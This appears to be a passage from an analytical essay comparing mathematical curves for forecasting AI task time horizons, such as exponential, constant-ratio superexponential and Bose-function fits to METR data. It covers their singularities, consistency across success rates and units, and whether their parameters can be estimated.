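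The forecast delays long horizons more than short ones because AI reaches the short ones before compute growth slows. The delays are also longer at 80% success than at 50%, because AI reaches a given horizon later at 80% success, when the slowdown has more effect.

A superexponential horizon would shorten these delays. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour, the first doubling takes 5.5 months and the pace of progress halves after two years. A one-month horizon then arrives 17 months late on the exponential trend, but only 8 months late with d = 0.92, because the horizon is already closer to one month when the slowdown begins. Whitfill and colleagues test the opposite case, in which extra compute becomes less effective at lengthening horizons. This corresponds to a d above 1 and makes the delays longer.

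The assumption about software matters as much as the shape of the curve. It rules out an AI that speeds up research by doing researchers' work, which is the main source of acceleration in Kwa's model. The paper that makes this assumption limits its forecasts to the period before such a feedback loop begins. Neither its model nor Kwa's uses a superexponential horizon, but the two differ on whether progress can accelerate while compute growth slows.

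## Which properties a good curve should have

The measurements leave forecasters a lot of freedom to choose a curve, so they also choose by the properties they think it should have. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* lists four properties that a forecaster might want:

1. The curve becomes infinite at a finite effective compute.
2. Its shape roughly matches the forecaster's intuitions.
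3. It roughly fits past data, without following a few unreliable points too closely.
4. It roughly agrees with forecasts from other trends, such as other benchmarks or revenue.

The criteria in the rest of this section are proposals and do not come from a published list. They concern whether a curve is internally consistent, how it behaves at its far end, and whether anyone could estimate its parameters.

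The AI Futures Project says that its constant-ratio curve has the singularity and fits the past. To test the curve against intuition, Eli Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be, without knowing what doubling ratio, d, his answers would imply. His estimates for going from 1 to 4 hours and from 1 to 4 weeks implied a d of about 0.93, while those for 1 to 4 weeks and 1 to 4 years implied about 0.7. By his intuitions, a constant d is too aggressive for short tasks relative to long ones. The group tried other formulas but found none that was both better and about as simple.

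This greatly affects when the curve becomes infinite. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour, the first doubling takes 5.5 months of progress at the recent rate, and d is 0.93 up to 32 hours and 0.7 after that. This curve reaches 32 hours after 23.9 months, half a month later than the curve with d = 0.92, but it becomes infinite at 33.5 months instead of 69. Lifland doesn't consider his estimates strong evidence about d, but he gives them substantial weight because there is little other evidence.

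### The exponential as a limit

A forecaster who isn't sure whether growth is exponential will consider values of d on both sides of 1, so the forecast shouldn't jump as d crosses 1. The constant-ratio curve meets this requirement. With a first doubling of 5.5 months, 18 doublings take 98.2 months at d = 0.999, 99 months at d = 1 and 99.8 months at d = 1.001. The singularity is also far off when d is just below 1. At d = 0.999 it is 5,500 months away, or about 458 years.

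The simplest hyperbola fails this test. Its doubling ratio is 0.5 whatever its parameters, so a forecaster can't gradually adjust it into an exponential.

### Starting dates and units

Two forecasters who believe in the same curve should get the same dates even if one starts later. In the worked example with d = 0.92, the horizon reaches 64 hours after 27.1 months, and the next doubling takes 3.33 months. A forecaster who starts there changes only the starting horizon and the first doubling time. With the same d, the singularity is 3.33/0.08 = 41.7 months further on, which is again 68.75 months from the original start.

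A forecaster who restarts a double exponential from a later point has to update both D and a, where the doubling time after n doublings is D/(1 + an). If a is 0.087 at first, it is 0.057 after six doublings. A forecaster who restarts there but keeps a at 0.087 expects the next 12 doublings to take 31 months instead of 34. The ratio a/D doesn't change, so holding that ratio fixed instead of a avoids the error. Similarly, a forecaster who expects faster growth "after three more doublings" postpones the change with every restart, and can avoid this by tying the change to a fixed horizon, such as eight hours.

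The choice of doublings as the unit shouldn't matter, because the same curve can also be described in triplings or tenfold increases. If each doubling takes 0.92 times as much progress as the last, each tripling takes 0.92^(log₂ 3) = 0.876 times as much as the last, and each tenfold increase takes 0.758 times as much. The first tripling takes 8.5 months, and 8.5/(1 − 0.876) again gives a singularity at about 69 months.

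The curve would also still work if METR averaged human times differently. METR uses the geometric mean and estimates that the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%. If the average human time for every task rose by 25%, every horizon would also rise by 25%, but D, d and x* would stay the same.

### Horizons at different success rates

An AI that succeeds at 80% of tasks of some length also succeeds at more than 50% of them, so its 80% horizon can never be longer than its 50% horizon. Forecasts of the two horizons should preserve this order.

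METR's logistic curve guarantees it at any one time, because

H₈₀ = H₅₀ × 4^(−1/β)

where β is the curve's slope. If β stays fixed, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. On the constant-ratio curve,

H₈₀ = 4^(−1/β) × H₀(1 − x/x*)^(−k)

so both horizons become infinite at the same x*, and therefore at the same effective compute.

The same is true of the 99% horizon and every other horizon below 100%. With a fixed slope, an AI close enough to x* would succeed almost every time at tasks of any given length. This claim is much stronger than saying that the AI outperforms people, and it would be very hard to check. METR says that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

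Forecasters who fit the two horizons separately can get an 80% horizon longer than the 50% horizon, which is impossible. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour with d = 0.92, the 50% horizon starts at five hours with d = 0.93, and the first doubling of each takes 5.5 months. The 80% horizon overtakes the 50% horizon after about 53 months, when both are over a century of working time, and becomes infinite almost ten months before the 50% horizon does.

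If β changes as AI improves, the horizons still can't cross, because 4^(−1/β) is below 1 for every positive β. But they can move in opposite directions. The table shows two AIs whose success at one-hour tasks stays the same while their slopes become flatter.

| Slope, β | 50% horizon, if the AI succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks | 80% horizon of the same AI | 50% horizon, if the AI succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks | 80% horizon of the same AI |
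| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 35 minutes |
| 0.5 | 81 hours | 5.1 hours | 5.4 hours | 20 minutes |
| 0.25 | 6,561 hours | 26 hours | 30 hours | 7 minutes |
| 0.1 | 3.5 billion hours | 3,325 hours | 4,783 hours | 16 seconds |

As β approaches zero, success rates stop depending on task length. The 50% and 80% horizons of the AI with a 90% success rate both go to infinity. For the AI with a 70% success rate, the 50% horizon goes to infinity but the 80% horizon goes to zero. A forecaster who expects slopes to flatten therefore has to specify which success rate the singularity applies to.

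Comparisons with people depend even more on the slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI's logistic curve crosses that of METR's human contractors. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Claude's horizon by this measure was 444 billion minutes, or about 3.7 million working years.

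The contractors had a slope of 0.56 and a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. For an AI with a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.66, the two curves cross at about 4,200 hours. Lowering the AI's slope to 0.60 moves the crossing to about 100 million hours, although it shortens the AI's 80% horizon only from 37 minutes to 30. Measurement error could easily change a slope by that much. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, by the person who proposed the definition, calls the trend in slopes noisy and prefers to extrapolate the horizon itself.

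"80% success" has more than one meaning. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a randomly chosen task of that length. In that analysis, the 80% horizon was about ten times shorter for random tasks, because the hardest ones lower the success rate. A statistician who works with METR also used random tasks but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement is mostly about the level of the trend, and it moved the forecasts in the analysis by less than two years. But switching definitions halfway through a trend would create a false bend.

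### A nearly exponential past

A good curve should allow for growth that has been close to exponential so far but steepens later, as could happen if long tasks turn out to share most of their skills. The constant-ratio curve doesn't, because with d = 0.92 the increase in effective compute needed for a doubling falls by 57% over any ten doublings in a row, whether they start at two seconds or two years.

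One curve that does allow it comes from research on population. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) calls it the Bose function. Written for the horizon, it is

H = H_B/(e^((x* − x)/T) − 1)

Far below x*, the exponential term is so large that subtracting 1 hardly matters, and H grows exponentially, doubling each time x increases by 0.69 × T. Close to x*, H is approximately H_B × T/(x* − x). Growth changes from exponential to hyperbolic when H is around H_B. The toy model in which an AI's error rate falls towards the human rate gives exactly this formula, with H_B equal to a/h_human.

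The next table shows several curves extended backwards to GPT-2's horizon of two seconds. All start from one hour with a first doubling of 5.5 months, and all except the exponential have a second doubling of 5.06 months. The actual 50% horizon took a little over 72 months to go from two seconds to an hour.

| Curve | Months from 2 seconds to 1 hour | Months from 1 hour to infinity |
| --- | --- | --- |
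| Exponential | 59 | Never infinite |
| Bose function | 65 | 24 |
| Constant-ratio, d = 0.92 | 101 | 69 |
| Double exponential | 254 | Never infinite |
| Log H quadratic in x | Horizon never below 110 seconds | Never infinite |

With these settings, the double exponential's horizon was never below 1.7 seconds, so it only just reaches GPT-2. Other settings would improve several of these backcasts, but the general pattern would remain. Curves that bend most strongly in the past bend less in the future. The Bose function bends late, so the same change between two doublings today puts its singularity at 24 months instead of 69.

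However, the Bose function can fit past data well and still predict poorly. It closely fits population growth from 10,000 BCE to 1700 CE, with a singularity in the year 3130, but after 1700 population grew much faster than the curve.

### Where the curve ends

A curve's long-run behavior should match the forecaster's assumptions about AI. If the forecaster expects AI to outperform people on tasks of every length, the time horizon measured relative to human performance should become infinite. If the forecaster expects a constant, nonzero risk of fatal errors, the horizon at a fixed success rate should stay finite, and a curve with a singularity is wrong even if it fits the data well.

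An AI has an infinite horizon if it can succeed at tasks of any finite length. The physicist who debated the idea on the AI Futures Project's blog compares this to having infinite energy. Moving n one-kilogram blocks by a metre takes n times as much energy as moving one, and no machine can move infinitely many. The comparison doesn't rule out an infinite horizon, because each task is finite and the AI Futures Project's definition gives the AI more time and computing power for longer tasks, just as a person gets more time. However, a machine that runs out of energy could never demonstrate an infinite horizon.

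Ord also points out that the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb grows superexponentially for a moment and then stops, having released a finite amount of energy. He argues that a hyperbola can still be a good model, despite its singularity, if it fits better than equally simple curves over a limited stretch. That stretch may be short in time and still cover an enormous range of capabilities.

If a curve becomes infinite at E*, a forecaster needs to know what happens beyond that point, where the constant-ratio formula fails. An extra rule can give every AI beyond E* an infinite horizon, but then a slightly superhuman AI has the same horizon as a vastly superhuman one.

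The Bose function also fails beyond x*, where it gives negative horizons, but the error rates behind it are still meaningful, so a forecaster can keep following them. In the earlier example, the AI's error rate matches the human rate after 37 months and falls to half the human rate 5.6 months later.

### Impossible speed near the singularity

Critics object that the curve implies absurdly fast progress. With the *AI 2027* settings, the 80% horizon would at some point grow by 100 orders of magnitude within nanoseconds, and no AI could make that many improvements to itself before an electron could cross a chip.

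The usual reply is that the forecast uses the horizon only as a measure of capability, and stops using it once it reaches a threshold, such as the horizon an Automated Coder needs. The table shows how fast the horizon grows at various points on the constant-ratio curve with d = 0.92 and a first doubling of 5.5 months.

| Horizon | Progress needed for the next doubling |
| --- | --- |
| 3 working years | 1.9 months |
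| 125 working years | 1.2 months |
| 1 million working years | 13 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ working years | 1 hour |
| 10¹³¹ working years | 1 nanosecond |

Kokotajlo's original three-year requirement and Lifland's 125-year one both fall before the part of the curve where the speeds are impossible. The curve also doesn't require an AI to improve itself once per doubling, because a developer could skip any number of doublings at once by training one better model.

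A milder version of the objection is harder to answer. With the *AI 2027* settings, the 80% horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks of progress. Critics ask what could make an AI so much more reliable in five weeks, when its developer's computing power, data and staff have hardly changed. An AI that works 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years to finish a thousand-year task, so nobody could observe the improvement.

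That example lies beyond the threshold, but similar jumps happen below it. On the same curve, the horizon grows from one working year to ten in 3.4 months of progress, while an exponential with the same first doubling time would need 15 months. Ten working years is Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it roughly doubles in 3.4 months. With a slope of 1, this doubling would raise the AI's success rate on ten-year projects from 29% to 80%.

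The yardstick reply doesn't help here, because the forecast uses this part of the curve. A forecaster has to show that such a small improvement in training could have such a large effect on ten-year projects, for instance because the AI already has nearly all the skills they need. titotal also wants strong evidence that the curve makes sense over the range where forecasters use it.

### Settings that someone can measure

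A curve is of little use if nobody can estimate its parameters. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's results from the start of 2026, in which ability rises linearly, quadratically, as a power of time, or towards a ceiling. Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. All four curves fitted about equally well.

| Curve for ability over time | Average date for a one-month 50% horizon | Average date for a 125-year 50% horizon |
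| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power of time | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The S-shaped curve almost never reached either horizon. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. Fitting it to the data hardly changed the estimate of that date from the author's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

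More long tasks would make the horizon estimates less uncertain. METR raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, among other additions, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But people had completed only 5 of those 31 tasks, and METR estimated the length of the others. The statistician who works with METR recalls hearing that, for some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times. A factor of three is more than one and a half doublings, which is a large error when trying to determine how much effective compute each doubling requires.

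The Bose function has the same number of parameters as the constant-ratio curve, but H_B has almost no effect on the curve while horizons are far below it. At a hundredth of H_B, the next doubling takes only about 1% less growth in effective compute than the current one. Researchers would have to estimate H_B another way, for example by measuring how often well-motivated people make fatal errors on long projects.

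Thomas Kwa prefers to model the share of AI research that AI can do. In his note for METR, he suggests estimating today's share from randomised trials, surveys of AI companies' staff, or records of real coding sessions. Repeating such studies, or giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones, would show how fast the share rises. These data are easier to get than success rates on ten-year projects, but they are still scarce.

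### Changing the capability scale

Measuring capability requires choosing a scale. In chess, an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially in strength. The two descriptions are equally correct. In the model Hilton uses for time horizons, log n_M likewise acts as an Elo rating, and it rises linearly when the horizon grows exponentially.

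A change of scale can also create a singularity. Take an exponential horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every 5.5 months, and define a new score

G = H/(1 − H/1,024)

For short horizons, G is almost the same as H. G becomes infinite when H reaches 1,024 hours, after 55 months, although nothing unusual has happened to the AI.

To remove a singularity, take the constant-ratio curve, again starting from one hour, and define

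R = 1 − H^(−1/k)

Since H = (1 − x/x*)^(−k), R equals x/x*, which rises in a straight line and passes 1 where H becomes infinite.

| Months of progress | H on the exponential (hours) | The same AI's score G | H on the constant-ratio curve (hours) | The same AI's score R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 33 | 64 | 68 | 229 | 0.48 |
| 49.5 | 512 | 1,024 | 39,400 | 0.72 |
| 55 | 1,024 | Infinite | 646,000 | 0.80 |
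| 68.75 | 5,793 | No meaning | Infinite | 1.00 |
| 80 | 23,900 | No meaning | No meaning | 1.16 |

Not every change of scale does this. If H goes to infinity, so does log H, at the same effective compute. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does, and moving between similar measures never creates or removes a singularity. R isn't similar to H, because it stays finite when H becomes infinite. Physicists had the same problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description had a singularity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the coordinates he used.

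For example, the ceiling on the share of research tasks that AI can do can determine whether the modelled research speed-up stays finite. If AI can do a share f of the tasks, and people's work on the rest is the only bottleneck, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). In Kwa's model, f follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, so the speed-up is 1 + (E/E½)^v, which grows as a power of effective compute, E, and stays finite. If the ceiling is 105%, as in the AI Futures Model, f reaches 100% when E is 20^(1/v) times E½, and the formula gives an infinite speed-up. With Kwa's ceiling, the speed-up at that point is only 21-fold. The AI Futures Model avoids the infinity by also counting the limited speed of AI's own work.

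The effective compute at which an AI first achieves a given success rate on a given task doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. On the exponential in the table, AI reaches 80% success on 64-hour tasks after 33 months of progress if H is the 80% horizon, whether a forecaster reports H, G or any other score. A singularity has a physical meaning only as a statement about which tasks AI can do. When G becomes infinite, AI can do tasks of up to 1,024 hours, whereas an infinite H means it can do tasks of every length.

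This also explains how the AI Futures Project can expect the horizon to reach infinity at a finite effective compute while expecting Epoch's Capabilities Index to rise linearly with log effective compute. Like R, the index could pass the critical point without a visible break. A forecaster who predicts that AI will be able to do any three-year coding project at a given effective compute doesn't need to decide which of the two scales is natural.

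### Comparing the curves

No curve has every desirable property. The constant-ratio curve is simple and consistent, but it can't combine a nearly exponential past with a much steeper future. The Bose function can, and it comes with an explanation of why the horizon becomes infinite, but nobody has the data to say when it will steepen. A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously could run a forecast with each curve instead of only varying d.

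The table doesn't cover agreement between success rates, which depends on the slope, or changes of scale, which depend on how the forecaster states the conclusion.

| Curve | Can it approach an exponential? | Same curve after a restart or change of unit? | Nearly exponential past and steeper future? | Where it ends | Beyond the singularity | Can current data fix its settings? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
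| Exponential | It is one | Yes | No | Always finite | No singularity | Yes, roughly |
| Exponential with one change of slope | Yes | Yes, if the change is at a fixed horizon | Yes | Always finite | No singularity | Only after the change |
| Constant-ratio | Yes | Yes | No | Infinite | Needs an extra rule | Hardly |
| Constant-ratio after a threshold | Yes | Yes, if the threshold is a fixed horizon | Yes | Infinite | Needs an extra rule | No |
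| Bose function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Infinite | Error rates keep their meaning | Needs human error rates on long tasks |
| Double exponential | Yes | Yes, with a/D fixed and the continuous formula | No | Always finite | No singularity | Hardly |
| Log H quadratic in x | Yes | Yes | No | Always finite | No singularity | Hardly |
| Simplest hyperbola | No | Yes | No | Infinite | Needs an extra rule | Yes, but it fits the older data badly |
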